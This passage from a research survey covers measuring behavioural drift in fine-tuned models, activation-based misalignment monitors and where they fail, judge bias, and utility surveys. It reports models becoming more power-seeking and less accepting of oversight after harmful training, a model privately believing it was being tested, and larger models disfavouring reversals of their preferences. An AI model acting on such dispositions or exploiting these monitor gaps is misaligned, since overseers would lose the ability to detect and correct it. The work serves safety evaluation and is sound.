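Kaplan wanted a behavioural test whose precision is known. Its basic unit is a stem, a question about one disposition, such as whether the model would let its operator stop or modify it. Another language model wrote six paraphrases of each stem. Answers to paraphrases of the same stem tend to agree, so Kaplan counted stems, not replies, as independent evidence. Treating every reply as independent would have understated the variance of some comparisons by a factor of three.

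Thirty stems test whether the model turns down resources, access or influence that its task does not require, and thirty more test whether it accepts human oversight. A third set is 35 harmful requests from a standard benchmark, without paraphrases. A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, classifies each reply, and hedged answers count as not aligned. Drift is the difference in the percentage of aligned replies between two versions.

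To create drift, Kaplan fine-tuned two open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 6,000 medical questions with answers. The dose is the share of correct answers that Kaplan replaced with harmful answers to the same questions. All versions of a model had the same amount of training on the same questions, so any drift from the version trained only on correct answers comes from the harmful answers. The unmodified model would have been a misleading reference, because training on correct answers alone lowered Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests by 19 percentage points.

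Kaplan knew in advance how much training the model would receive, but not how much that training would change its dispositions. A result showing no change could therefore mean either that the test had missed a change or that the training had not produced one.

The null test compares a model with itself. Kaplan ran each of 40 configurations through every question twice, so the true difference between the two samples was zero. On the self-interest questions, the measured difference was typically about 3 points. Its 95% confidence interval excluded zero in two of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance.

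### How small a change the test can detect

Kaplan divided the noise in each comparison into three parts. Scoring the same replies twice showed that the classifier contributed 2% to 16% of the noise. The models' randomness contributed 73% to 96%, and real differences from question to question made up the rest. Adding questions would therefore improve precision, while a better classifier would barely help.

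The smallest detectable drift is 2.8 standard errors. A reading has to be 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant at the 5% level, and the true drift has to be another 0.84 beyond that for the reading to be significant 80% of the time. On self-interest, the smallest detectable drift was about 3 points for Qwen when it reasoned before answering, because about 95% of its answers were aligned and they therefore varied little. It was 6.5 to 8 points for Qwen with reasoning switched off and 8 to 11 for Llama. On harmful requests, it was 11 to 23 points.

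Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of stems. Lowering the threshold from 10.8 points to 5 therefore takes (10.8 ÷ 5)² ≈ 4.7 times as many stems, or about 140 instead of 30.

When the test finds no drift, Kaplan reports how much drift it could have missed. This bound is the distance from zero to the farther end of the 90% confidence interval. For Qwen with reasoning on and a dose of 75%, the interval ran from −2.9 to +0.9, so the bound is 2.9 points. With reasoning off and a dose of 25%, the interval ran from −9.2 to +0.3. That result also counts as no detectable drift, but it is compatible with a fall of 9 points. Even the 2.9-point bound is somewhat optimistic because it leaves out variation between servers, and readings of the same unmodified model on different servers varied by up to about 3 points.

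### Why one overall score missed the change

Before the main experiments, Kaplan ran a broader test of seven dispositions on Qwen with reasoning on. Training only on harmful advice lowered the overall score by 2.6 points, which was within the noise. But self-interested answers became much more common, lowering the aligned rate on that disposition by about 18 points, and acceptance of oversight fell by about 16 points, though that result was borderline. If two of seven dispositions fall by 17 points and the others don't change, the average falls by only about 5 points, roughly the margin of error in that run.

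Reporting each disposition separately also has drawbacks. With seven independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 30%. And a disposition chosen because it moved a lot will probably show a smaller change when retested. Kaplan wrote new stems for the two dispositions that had moved, and the fall in self-interest shrank from 18 points to 12.

### How reasoning hid the change

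The main experiments varied the dose. The table shows drift on the self-interest questions, in percentage points. It also shows the measured shift in Qwen's internal activity associated with power-seeking, as a percentage of the shift at a dose of 100%.

| Harmful share of training data | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Qwen, internal reading | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | 20% | not tested |
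| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | 49% | not tested |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | 71% | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | 94% | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | 100% | −30.6 |

Harmful training changed Qwen before the harmful share reached about 90%, although the first column alone makes the model look resistant until then. At a harmful share of 75%, the internal reading had already moved 71% as far as it would at 100%, and so had the answers that the same parameters produce with reasoning off. Similarly, on medical questions that Kaplan had kept out of training, Qwen at 75% gave harmful advice on 2% with reasoning on and 42% with it off. Llama has no reasoning phase, and its answers moved together with its internal readings.

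A few sentences of reasoning were enough to hide most of the drift. In a separate experiment at a dose of 75%, 256 tokens of reasoning reduced the measured drift from 21 points to 5, even though Kaplan cut off the reasoning before it was finished in most runs. When Kaplan replaced the reasoning with rows of dots or one repeated sentence, drift was about 15 points, compared with 23 when nothing came before the answer. That difference was clear in only one of four comparisons.

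At 75%, the model rarely gave an aligned answer after misaligned reasoning, doing so in only 6 of 349 replies. By contrast, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in 40% to 80% of misaligned responses from a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks.

Kaplan offers three explanations, which may all be partly right. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may mainly have changed how the model answers without reasoning. Reasoning may also bring back the effects of the original safety training. Finally, reasoning makes every version more aligned, which leaves less room for differences at the top of the scale, although this could not hide a drift of 30 points. Fine-tuning on answers that include reasoning would test the first explanation, but nobody has yet reported doing so with this series of doses.

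Kaplan concludes that evaluators should test models with reasoning both on and off. In the answers Kaplan tested, the problem did not appear at doses below 90% when reasoning was on, but operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save money, which removes that protection. The pattern comes from one small model, mostly with a single training run per dose, so it may differ in larger models. The size of the effect also depends on the model tested. Risky financial advice moved Llama by 41 points on self-interest but Qwen, with reasoning on, by only 6, and the Qwen result was marginal.

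### Persona vectors and trait-space monitoring

Kaplan's internal readings come from a family of methods that look for a trait in a network's activations, the lists of numbers it computes while processing text. Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced one such method, persona vectors. It requires only a plain-language description of a trait to collect activations associated with the trait and with its absence (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). The persona vector is the average of the first group minus the average of the second.

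Suppose activations have only two numbers, and their averages are (3, 1) with the trait and (1, 1) without it. The vector is the difference, (2, 0), so only the first number matters. If fine-tuning moves a model's average activation from (1, 2) to (1.5, 5), it has moved about 3 units in total, but only 0.5 in the direction of the trait.

In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) combined seven such directions: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (acceptance of correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, they wrote five system prompts that embody it and five that contradict it, and paired each prompt with 30 questions. They computed each direction once, as the difference between the original model's average activations under the two sets of prompts. At each checkpoint during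 fine-tuning, they ran 115 neutral prompts and recorded how far the average activation had moved along each of the seven directions.

To assess danger from these seven numbers, Nghiem and colleagues fitted a statistical model that uses them to predict the rate of misaligned answers. They fitted it on four fine-tuning datasets for which they had measured that rate. They counted a checkpoint as dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned. The monitor therefore needs access to activations and to earlier fine-tuning runs, including some harmful ones, whose behaviour has been measured.

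They tested the monitor on four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and three held-out datasets. Of 468 checkpoints, 217 were dangerous. The monitor missed four of these and raised five false alarms. The table compares it with other signals on the same checkpoints.

| Signal | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Seven traits | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| One persona vector, for "evil" | 3.7% | 25.5% |
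| Size of the weight change, layer by layer | 17.1% | 10.8% |
| Overall size of the activation change | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Learned features | 31.8% | 19.9% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |
| Overall size of the weight change | 50.2% | 16.7% |

The results in the top row depend on the choice of statistical model. They come from a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. A simple linear model using the same seven traits missed 16.6% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 21.1% of safe ones.

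The unseen datasets were also fairly similar to the familiar ones. Two of the three consisted of bad professional advice, and the calibration data included bad medical advice. When Nghiem and colleagues left the medical data out of calibration and tested on it, the monitor missed 85% of the dangerous checkpoints for Llama and all of them for Qwen and Gemma. When the calibration data contained no harmful advice except dangerous tips about extreme sports, it missed 7.6%. Without those tips, it missed 68%. The monitor apparently needs to be calibrated on some dangerous fine-tuning of each model, though not necessarily on the same subject.

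Harmless training also moves the readings. In Kaplan's experiment, correct advice alone shifted Qwen's reading for power-seeking, and the further shift from harmful advice was only about half as large. Nghiem and colleagues trained models on matched pairs of dangerous and sensible answers about extreme sports. For Llama, the sensible answers moved the readings 72% as much as the dangerous ones, but the pattern across the seven traits was different, and the monitor flagged only 0.9% of safe checkpoints while missing 6.2% of dangerous ones. A single trait reading is therefore a poor indicator of harmful training unless the evaluator has a harmless fine-tune to compare it with. Repeated training runs also matter, because two of Kaplan's runs on the same data could differ by about 20% of the full shift on some traits.

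The monitor gave little advance warning. In 16 of 24 dangerous runs, it raised the alarm at the same checkpoint where behaviour crossed the threshold; it was earlier in four runs and later in four. Its practical use is to save money by showing which checkpoints are worth a full behavioural test.

The monitor also transferred badly to some successors. When calibrated on the smaller models, it missed every dangerous checkpoint of a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, although recalibrating on that model reduced the misses to 16.4%. When fine-tuning changed all the parameters instead of a small added set, the old monitor missed about 22%. It failed on models that started out misaligned, and recalibration did not properly fix this. An evaluator could reuse the monitor for a series of similar fine-tunes, but a newly pretrained successor would need new trait directions and calibration runs.

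### Comparing weights and learned features

If a successor inherits its predecessor's parameters, an evaluator can subtract one set from the other without running either model. Nghiem and colleagues' results suggest that the size of the difference is a poor indicator of harm, since measuring the overall size missed half of the dangerous checkpoints. Measuring it layer by layer worked better, probably because this keeps some information about where the parameters changed. Constanza Fierro and Fabien Roger (2026) examined the changed weights themselves and found preliminary evidence that emergent misalignment can be detected in them. Subtraction doesn't help if the successor was pretrained from scratch, because its parameters don't correspond to its predecessor's.

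Feature comparison uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as combinations of a few learned patterns, called features. The evaluator checks which features have become stronger or weaker. This requires activations and a trained autoencoder, but the evaluator doesn't have to choose a list of traits in advance. Galichin and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning mostly changes how strongly a model uses features it already has. This is encouraging because features learned from the predecessor should still apply to its descendant. However, the autoencoders in Nghiem and colleagues' comparison missed nearly a third of dangerous checkpoints. They had only 256 features and were trained on the original model's activations, without any information about misalignment.

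In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. During Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The training rewards accurate rebuilding rather than truthful description, so the researchers confirmed such findings by independent methods.

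*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) explains why Anthropic's interpretability team now sees a greater need for tools like these. It reports that the team has moved away from trying to explain networks completely and towards work that can help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is that written reasoning may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, so an evaluator who reads only the text will see less of what led to an answer. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, test and deploy monitors that read activations directly.

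### When a judge's biases cancel

Evaluators without access to a model's internals can only use behavioural tests, most of which rely on another AI model as judge. Kaplan argues that the judge need not be more capable than the models it rates, because its biases cancel in the comparison if they are the same for the predecessor and the successor.

A little algebra shows how far this is right. Suppose the judge labels a fraction a of truly aligned replies as aligned, and wrongly does the same for a fraction b of misaligned ones. If the true aligned rate is p, the measured rate is b + (a − b)p. Subtracting one version's measured rate from the other's gives

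measured change = (a − b) × true change

The constant b has cancelled. The factor a − b remains, so the measured change has the right direction but is too small. With a = 0.95 and b = 0.15, a true fall from 90% to 60% appears as a fall from 87% to 63%, or 24 points instead of 30. Kaplan's classifier for medical advice had this fault. It recognised only 77% of answers known to be harmful, so the 42% it reported for Qwen at a dose of 75% probably corresponds to a true rate of about 55%.

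All this assumes that a and b are the same for both versions. Suppose the successor writes more persuasively, and the judge now accepts 40% of its misaligned replies instead of 15%. If the true aligned rate falls 10 points, from 80% to 70%, the measured rate falls only half a point, from 79% to 78.5%. If the true rate stays at 80%, the measured rate rises by 5 points.

Kaplan says the null test demonstrates the cancellation directly, but the test only compares a model with itself, so the judge's error rates have to match. It can't show whether they still match when the model changes, and some of Kaplan's results suggest that they may not. The classifier assigned a category even to replies based on a misreading of the question. With these replies included, Qwen with reasoning off appeared 5 points more aligned after training on correct advice. Excluding them reduced the gain to 2.5 points,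 which was no longer distinguishable from zero. The large effects remained after this exclusion; the drift at a dose of 75% fell only from 30 points to 28.

A consistent judge can also miss a change. Kaplan had a second judge grade the replies from 1 to 7. The classifier had detected Qwen's increased compliance with harmful requests with reasoning on, but the second judge did not. On self-interest, this judge had already given the top score to 97% of the replies from the version trained on correct advice, so it had little room to record an improvement. Even a good judge cannot correct for a model that behaves differently because it recognises the test.

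In Kaplan's experiments the classifier was also far larger than the models it rated, so they did not test the case that worries evaluators most, in which the successor is more capable than its judge and may cause it to err more often. One remedy is to have people label a sample of replies from each version and estimate a and b separately for each. Kaplan's check used 60 replies, which is enough to find gross errors in the classifier but too few to show whether it errs at the same rates on two versions.

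## Utility functions fitted to language models' choices

Scoring a model's dispositions one at a time can show that it has changed, but not how it weighs one outcome against another. To measure this more directly, researchers show a language model many pairs of outcomes, make it choose one from each pair, and look for a utility function that explains the choices. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known of these choice surveys, on 23 models, in *Utility Engineering*.

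### From choices to numbers

The survey used 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid hitting the Earth. Each prompt described two outcomes, labelled A and B, and asked which state of the world the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. Mazeika and colleagues ran most prompts ten times. They also presented each pair in the opposite order, because some models favour one label. The share of answers choosing an outcome estimates the probability that the model prefers it to the other.

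Asking a model about all 124,750 possible pairs of 500 outcomes would take a lot of compute. Mazeika and colleagues therefore began with a random selection of pairs, fitted a first set of utilities, and then repeatedly added pairs whose outcomes had similar estimated utilities or had appeared in few comparisons.

They fitted the utilities with a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. It assumes that an outcome's utility varies a little each time the model considers it. The utility of outcome x follows a normal distribution with mean μx and variance σx², and the language model picks whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment. This gives

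P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 1, the fraction is 1/√2, or about 0.71, and the model picks x 76% of the time. A computer searches for the means and variances that best reproduce all the observed choices. The mean for each outcome is its fitted utility.

Doubling the gap between the means, or cutting both variances to a quarter of their values, raises the choice probability from 76% to 92%. As with a Boltzmann-rational system, a stronger preference and a more consistent chooser can therefore produce the same choice probabilities. The Bradley–Terry model, a common alternative, is the Boltzmann formula for two options and gives 73% for a gap of 1.

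In decision theory, the spacing between utilities comes from choices between gambles, whereas here it comes from how consistently the model chooses one option over another. To test whether the two methods agree, Mazeika and colleagues added gambles to the survey, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. They compared each gamble's fitted utility with the probability-weighted average utility of its prizes. The mismatch was smaller in more capable models, so their fitted utilities were closer to those of an expected-utility maximiser.

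### Coherence, convergence and resistance to change

More capable models also chose more decisively, which Mazeika and colleagues interpret as a sign of completeness. To test transitivity, they sampled sets of three outcomes and counted how many produced circular preferences. Random answers would do so in 25% of sets, but the largest models' answers did so in less than 1%. The fitted utilities also predicted held-out choices more accurately for larger models.

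Mazeika and colleagues then compared models by treating each one's fitted utilities as a vector, a list of numbers in a fixed order, and computing the cosine similarity between every two vectors. Cosine similarity is the sum of the products of matching entries, divided by the product of the vectors' lengths. The more capable two models were, the more similar their utilities tended to be. They call this utility convergence and suspect that it comes from overlapping pretraining data.

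They also asked how models rate changes to their own preferences. For a sample of outcome pairs, they added to the survey a future in which the model's preference between the two had reversed. A reversal's severity is the gap between the two original utilities. The "corrigibility score" is the correlation between a reversal's severity and the utility the model assigns to it, so a low score means that the model particularly dislikes reversals of its strongest preferences. Scores fell as models got larger.

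Mazeika and colleagues caution that this does not show models actively resisting changes to their values. A model that strongly prefers less poverty to an asteroid impact has an ordinary reason to give a low rating to a future in which an AI prefers the impact. Larger models may better understand what reversing those preferences would lead to. The result still suggests that a capable model may prefer a successor that shares its strongest preferences.

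### Comparing two versions

An evaluator can run the same survey on a predecessor and its successor. Both versions need the same outcomes, wording and settings, and preferably the same pairs. Adaptive selection may choose different pairs for each version, because it picks outcomes that the model being tested values about equally. A list short enough to ask about every pair avoids this problem. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) used 144 scenarios and collected answers on all 10,296 pairs.

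The next step is to correlate the two sets of fitted utilities. Correlation is safer than cosine similarity, which changes when a constant is added to the utilities. For the successor that swapped its predecessor's top two outcomes, with utilities of 0, 1, 3 and 2 instead of 0, 1, 2 and 3, the correlation is 0.8 and the cosine similarity is 0.93. Adding 10 to every utility changes neither objective and leaves the correlation at 0.8, but it raises the cosine similarity to 0.998. The two measures are equal if each model's utilities average zero.

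Noise makes two versions look less alike than they are. Suppose each fitted utility is a stable value plus a random error. A survey's reliability is the share of the variance in its fitted utilities that comes from the stable values. Independent errors increase the variance of each set of utilities but not the covariance between them, so the observed correlation equals the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. To recover the true correlation, the evaluator divides by that square root. If the observed correlation is 0.72 and the reliabilities are 0.9 and 0.8, the corrected figure is

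0.72 / √(0.9 × 0.8) ≈ 0.85

The evaluator can estimate each reliability with a null test, which runs the whole survey twice on the same version and correlates the results. These estimates need to be accurate. If the true reliabilities were 0.95 and 0.9, the corrected correlation would be only 0.78. Estimates that are too low can even produce a corrected correlation above 1.

A correlation can also be high despite a dangerous change. Suppose a successor and its predecessor assign the same utilities to 495 of 500 outcomes, and the other five concern shutdown. If the predecessor rated each of those five one standard deviation above its average, and the successor rates them one below, the correlation is still 0.98. Distances between reward functions have the same weighting problem. Evaluators should therefore report results separately for the outcomes that matter most for safety.

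### What unrelated models have in common

Nearly any model trained on human writing, whoever built it, will prefer a fall in poverty to an asteroid impact, so agreement on such outcomes is weak evidence that a successor inherited anything from its predecessor.

Suppose 80% of the noise-corrected variance in each version's utilities comes from preferences that all models share. The utilities of two unrelated models would then have a correlation of 0.80. If those of a predecessor and its successor have a correlation of 0.85, the extra 0.05 must come from the remaining 20% of the variance. The correlation between the parts specific to each version is therefore only 0.05 / 0.20 = 0.25.

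Shared response habits can inflate the figure too. If two models both tend to choose the longer description, they will agree on many pairs regardless of the outcomes described. Correcting for noise doesn't remove the habit, because it recurs whenever the evaluator repeats the survey and so counts as reliable. Rewording the outcomes so that different options have the longer descriptions would expose the habit.

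Evaluators can survey unrelated models to estimate how much their preferences overlap. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova et al., 2026) tested 20 models from ten providers on which questions they would rather answer and which work tasks they would rather do. Across ten types of question, the median rank correlation between two models was about 0.79. A successor whose correlation with its predecessor is 0.79 on this test is therefore no more similar to it than two typical models are to each other. For work tasks from nine sectors of the economy, correlations were around 0.5 to 0.6, with some pairs of models near zero.

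Fitted utilities distinguish models better when the outcomes are ones people disagree about. Mazeika and colleagues had a language model answer as various American politicians, and fitted utilities to each. The correlation was 0.98 between the simulated Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who are political allies, but 0.13 between the simulated Sanders and Donald Trump. If the outcomes had been ones that nearly everyone ranks alike, the utilities of the simulated Sanders and Trump might also have been strongly correlated.

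### Small changes to the outcomes

Critics have questioned whether the choices are coherent enough for a utility function to describe them. In the ladder experiment by Ajayi and colleagues, models often ranked a worse version of an outcome above a better one when they compared each with the same outside statement. For example, a curve with win rates of 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 48%, 75% and 90%, from the lowest rung to the highest, would fail their test because it dips at the fifth rung.

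When the models compared two rungs of a ladder directly, they picked the higher one 97% of the time on average, so misunderstanding the ladders does not explain the failures. The models were least coherent on personal freedom and religion, and most coherent on outcomes about life and species. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models may be reproducing disagreements in the text they learned from.

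The score measures the absence of reversals better than it measures sensitivity to what is at stake. A curve fails the test if it has a single small dip, even if it is otherwise close to a steady rise, as most were. But a flat curve passes, so a model can score well without responding to the differences between rungs at all. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, but its curves were notably flat.

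Turning reasoning on raised the score of GPT-5.4 Nano, a small OpenAI model, from 25.3% to 58.2%, and the standard GPT-5.4's from 41.3% to 58.6%. An evaluator who surveyed a model with reasoning off and its successor with reasoning on could mistake the effect of reasoning for a change in the model.

### Tests from economics

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested twelve models on choices between investments, each with an expected return and a standard deviation to measure risk. The models had to answer with a single token, the unit in which they produce text. Before choosing a token, a language model gives every candidate a score called a logit, and a fixed formula turns the scores into probabilities. Buchanan and Foster showed that this formula is exactly a random utility model, in which a chooser maximises utility plus random noise, with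 the logits as the utilities.

Some utility function always fits a model's choices from a single menu, which is a version of Bales's objection that any behaviour maximises something. Testing whether the same utilities still fit when the menu changes is more informative, and Buchanan and Foster did this with a set of axioms.

The models did well on the axioms that concern the investments themselves. They ranked investments transitively, rejected any that had both a lower return and a higher risk, and responded smoothly to gradual changes. They did worse when only the presentation changed. Moving an investment to another position on the menu could change the value a model attached to it, and adding a third, plainly worse investment could change how strongly the model preferred one of the original two.

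This second failure violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Suppose a language model picks A 60% of the time and B 40%. If a poor third option takes 10% of the choices, A and B should fall to 54% and 36%, which keeps the ratio between them at 3 to 2. If they fall to 48% and 42%, no fixed set of utilities in this kind of utility model fits the choices from both sets of options.

Buchanan and Foster conclude that the order of a model's preferences is fairly stable but the strength of those preferences is not. The Thurstonian fit uses that strength to set the distances between outcomes, so an evaluator comparing two versions of a model should also report a rank correlation, which uses only the order. The finding applies to quick answers about one kind of financial choice, and models that reason before answering may behave differently.

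### One utility function or several

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) argue in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* that a single utility function is often the wrong description of a model's preferences. Suppose a model answers a third of the time from the ranking A, B, C, a third from B, C, A and a third from C, A, B. Each ranking is coherent, but the model's overall choices form a cycle, because it picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time.

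Chawla and colleagues surveyed seven open models on four sets of 50 items. One set came from the Moral Machine, a study of which people a runaway car should spare. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

The researchers tested statistically for violations of a stricter rule than the absence of cycles. If a model prefers x to y and y to z, it should pick x over z at least as often as it makes either of the other two choices. For nearly every model and set of items, violations were more common than a single utility function with uniform noise allows. The result held when the researchers kept the wording and order fixed.

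However, Mazeika and colleagues' version of the Thurstonian model gives each outcome its own variance, so it can break this rule too. Suppose x, y and z have mean utilities of 2, 1 and 0 and variances of 15, 1 and 1. The formula predicts that the language model picks y over z 76% of the time but x over z only 69% of the time. Some of the violations may therefore come from uneven noise rather than several rankings. Uneven noise can't explain a true cycle like the one in GPT-OSS 20B, because under the Thurstonian model the outcome with the higher mean always wins more than half the time.

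Chawla and colleagues also fitted a model that allows up to five rankings. It usually predicted held-out choices at least as well as a single ranking did, with the largest gains on the moral dilemmas and on the half-lives of isotopes. Half-lives are facts, so multiple rankings do not always reflect competing values. On city populations, DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. An evaluator who saw a similar split on moral questions might mistake confusion for a conflict of values.

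Averaging over several rankings can hide a change between versions. Suppose a predecessor answers from one ranking 90% of the time and from the reverse ranking 10% of the time. A successor with a 60–40 split has the same majority preference on every pair, so its utilities keep the same order. But it answers from the reverse ranking four times as often, and each user sees only one answer. Chawla and colleagues found some pairs of models that were similar on average but had conflicting rankings, and others that differed on average but shared a ranking.

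They also found that models from the same family can have different preferences. On the moral dilemmas, the rank correlation between Google's Gemma 3 12B and its newer, larger Gemma 4 31B was only 0.06. The newer model's ranking was much closer to that of OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B.

### Order, wording and format

Some models pick "A" whichever outcome it stands for. Mazeika and colleagues argue that this expresses indifference when a model has to choose. Averaging over both orders of the outcomes turns such answers into a 50–50 split, and the fitted utilities then predict held-out choices much better. Frontier models had this problem only when the two outcomes had similar utilities.

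They also tried other languages, typing errors, different phrasings and labels, and long software logs placed before the question. For both GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the utilities were highly correlated across these variations. This is evidence that the results don't depend on one particular prompt, though only for two models and one type of question.

Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, changed the type of question. Eight models answered questions about 15 outcomes that might matter to an AI, such as shutdown or losing its memory between conversations. Hung used five formats:

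- a forced choice between two outcomes
- a points game with a cost that rises in numbered steps
- the same kind of game with the cost described in words
- a direct question about how much of one outcome is worth how much of another
- a prediction of the model's own next choice

Three models, including Claude, gave too few usable answers for the main analysis. For the other five, Hung found that only 12.4% of the variance that distinguished one model from another persisted across formats. The other 87.6% depended on the combination of model, format and outcome. In simulated data with no format effect, the format-dependent share was below 36.5% in 95% of cases.

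Hung also calculated how well a model's profile, averaged over the five formats, would generalise to other formats. The coefficient was 0.348 on a scale from 0 to 1, and reaching 0.80 would require averaging over about 38 formats. By the same formula, the coefficient for a single format is only about 0.10.

These results are compatible with those of Mazeika and colleagues. Their outcomes ranged from trivial gifts to global catastrophes, so most of the variation came from differences between outcomes that every model recognises. Hung set aside what the models had in common and studied only how they differed, which is what an evaluator comparing two versions needs to know. Hung's formats may also measure different things, since predicting a choice differs from making one. The study covered five models and 15 outcomes, so the exact percentages may not hold in other surveys. But a null test that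 repeats one format will overstate reliability if the evaluator wants conclusions that hold in other formats.

Exchange rates, meaning how many units of one good a model would trade for another, are especially fragile. To estimate them, Mazeika and colleagues fitted the curve U = a ln(N) + b, where U is utility and N is the number of units. They reported that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Because of the logarithm, a small error in utility becomes a large error in the rate. If a is 0.5, shifting one good's utility by 0.5 multiplies the rate by 2.7. Hung, Trhlik and colleagues (2026) found that changing the deployment context altered exchange rates by a median factor of 2.47.

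### Results on newer models

Wang and colleagues repeated the main coherence tests on models as recent as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They also made the models start the task they had chosen, so that the choice had a consequence. More capable models had stronger preferences and fewer cycles in their choices between questions. The correlation between capability and cycle rate was −0.67.

Part of the trend towards coherence may come from position bias, which can create cycles by itself. When Wang and colleagues left out the most biased models, the correlation weakened to −0.60 for questions and to −0.25 for work tasks, where it covered 13 models and was no longer distinguishable from zero. Wang and colleagues prefer the unfiltered results because they count choices that depend on position as incoherent, whatever the cause. Mazeika and colleagues would treat many of the same answers as indifference.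 Counting position bias suits a developer who wants to know whether reordering the options can manipulate a model, but averaging it out is better for learning which outcomes the model favours.

Their results support only part of the convergence finding. On work tasks, stronger models agreed more with each other, but so did weaker models. This suggests that the two groups have different preferences, rather than that weak models' preferences are scattered and converge as capability grows.

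Fitted utilities also predicted held-out choices well in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, but this does not show whether they predict what models do outside the survey.

*AI Wellbeing*, a later paper from the Center for AI Safety, where several of the *Utility Engineering* researchers work, compares three kinds of evidence about what models treat as good or bad for them: choices between experiences, the models' own reports, and effects on behaviour such as ending a conversation. The study covered 56 models, according to Fortune (2026). The paper reports that the measures agree more as models scale, which suggests that Hung's format problem may shrink with capability. However, measures can agree about what models in general like and still disagree about how two models differ.

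### Comparing checkpoints

Researchers have also used Thurstonian fits to compare a model before and after further training. Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to match the preferences of a simulated panel of American citizens. Its agreement with the panel's majority on held-out questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. The survey therefore detected a deliberate change in preferences, though this was an easy test because the training questions had the same format as the survey questions.

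Most other comparisons have measured how firm a model's preferences are, not what they are. The Arcadia Alignment research note *your model organisms might be fried* introduced one such measure, μ-decisiveness. As *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) describes it, researchers ask the model which of two items it feels more positively about, drawing from a pool of 500 people, places, objects and ideas. They fit utilities to the answers and average |2P − 1| over all pairs, where P is the fitted probability of choosing one item over the other. A pair contributes 0.52 if P = 0.76 and nothing if P = 0.5.

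The Arcadia team tested model organisms, which are models that researchers have deliberately given a flaw to study it, and found that decisiveness fell in almost all of them. They argue that this makes model organisms poor stand-ins for real models. One commenter agreed that the measure might show something real but thought the other evidence of damage was weak.

*Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto* (Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues, 2026) used the measure to compare two ways of training a model on synthetic documents. The usual way is to fine-tune the finished model. The paper's alternative, grafting, is to train the model as it was after pretraining and then add the resulting change in parameters to the finished model. The table shows decisiveness multiplied by 100. The first two rows are averages over four planted behaviours, and the third covers one.

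| Model | Before | Usual fine-tuning | Grafting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 65.3 | 33.4 | 44.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.8 | 41.6 | 73.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67.7 | 56.8 | 63.4 |

Decisiveness does not depend on which option a model prefers, so a successor that reversed every one of its predecessor's preferences would get the same score. P = 0.24 contributes 0.52, just as P = 0.76 does. The measure can show that training has made a model's preferences less decisive, but an evaluator needs the correlation between the two models' utilities to tell whether the successor prefers different things.

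Less decisive choices make the fitted utilities noisier, so the raw correlation between versions can fall even if the underlying preferences are the same. This noise is especially likely to be mistaken for a change in preferences in experiments with planted objectives, because the fine-tuning that plants the objective often makes choices less decisive too. Researchers can account for the extra noise by measuring the reliability of the fitted utilities separately for each version.

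Fine-tuning need not reduce a model's coherence. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) tested several remedies on narrowly fine-tuned models. Adding more reasoning to the training answers did not fully restore coherence, and changing the tone of politically slanted answers about economics made no clear difference. Mixing harmless data with those answers restored coherence to its original level.

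## Whether fitted utilities predict what models do

Fitted utilities help forecast misalignment only if the same preferences guide the model's behaviour outside the survey. Two studies from 2026 tested this by measuring models' preferences and then giving the models other requests in separate conversations.

### Advice and refusals

Slama, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tested five frontier models, labelled A to E, from two companies in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026). For every pair among 72 entities that could receive donations, they asked each model which had the more positive impact on the world, then turned its answers into a ranking. They also asked each model to rank 36 of the entities directly. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.91 or 0.92 for every model.

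In new conversations, a simulated user who had won $1,000 in a lottery asked which of two entities to give it to. All five models recommended the entities they had ranked highly, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because the donation question is almost the same as the ranking question. Someone who asks where to donate usually wants to do good, so a model that believes one entity does more good will recommend it, whether or not the model cares who gets the money.

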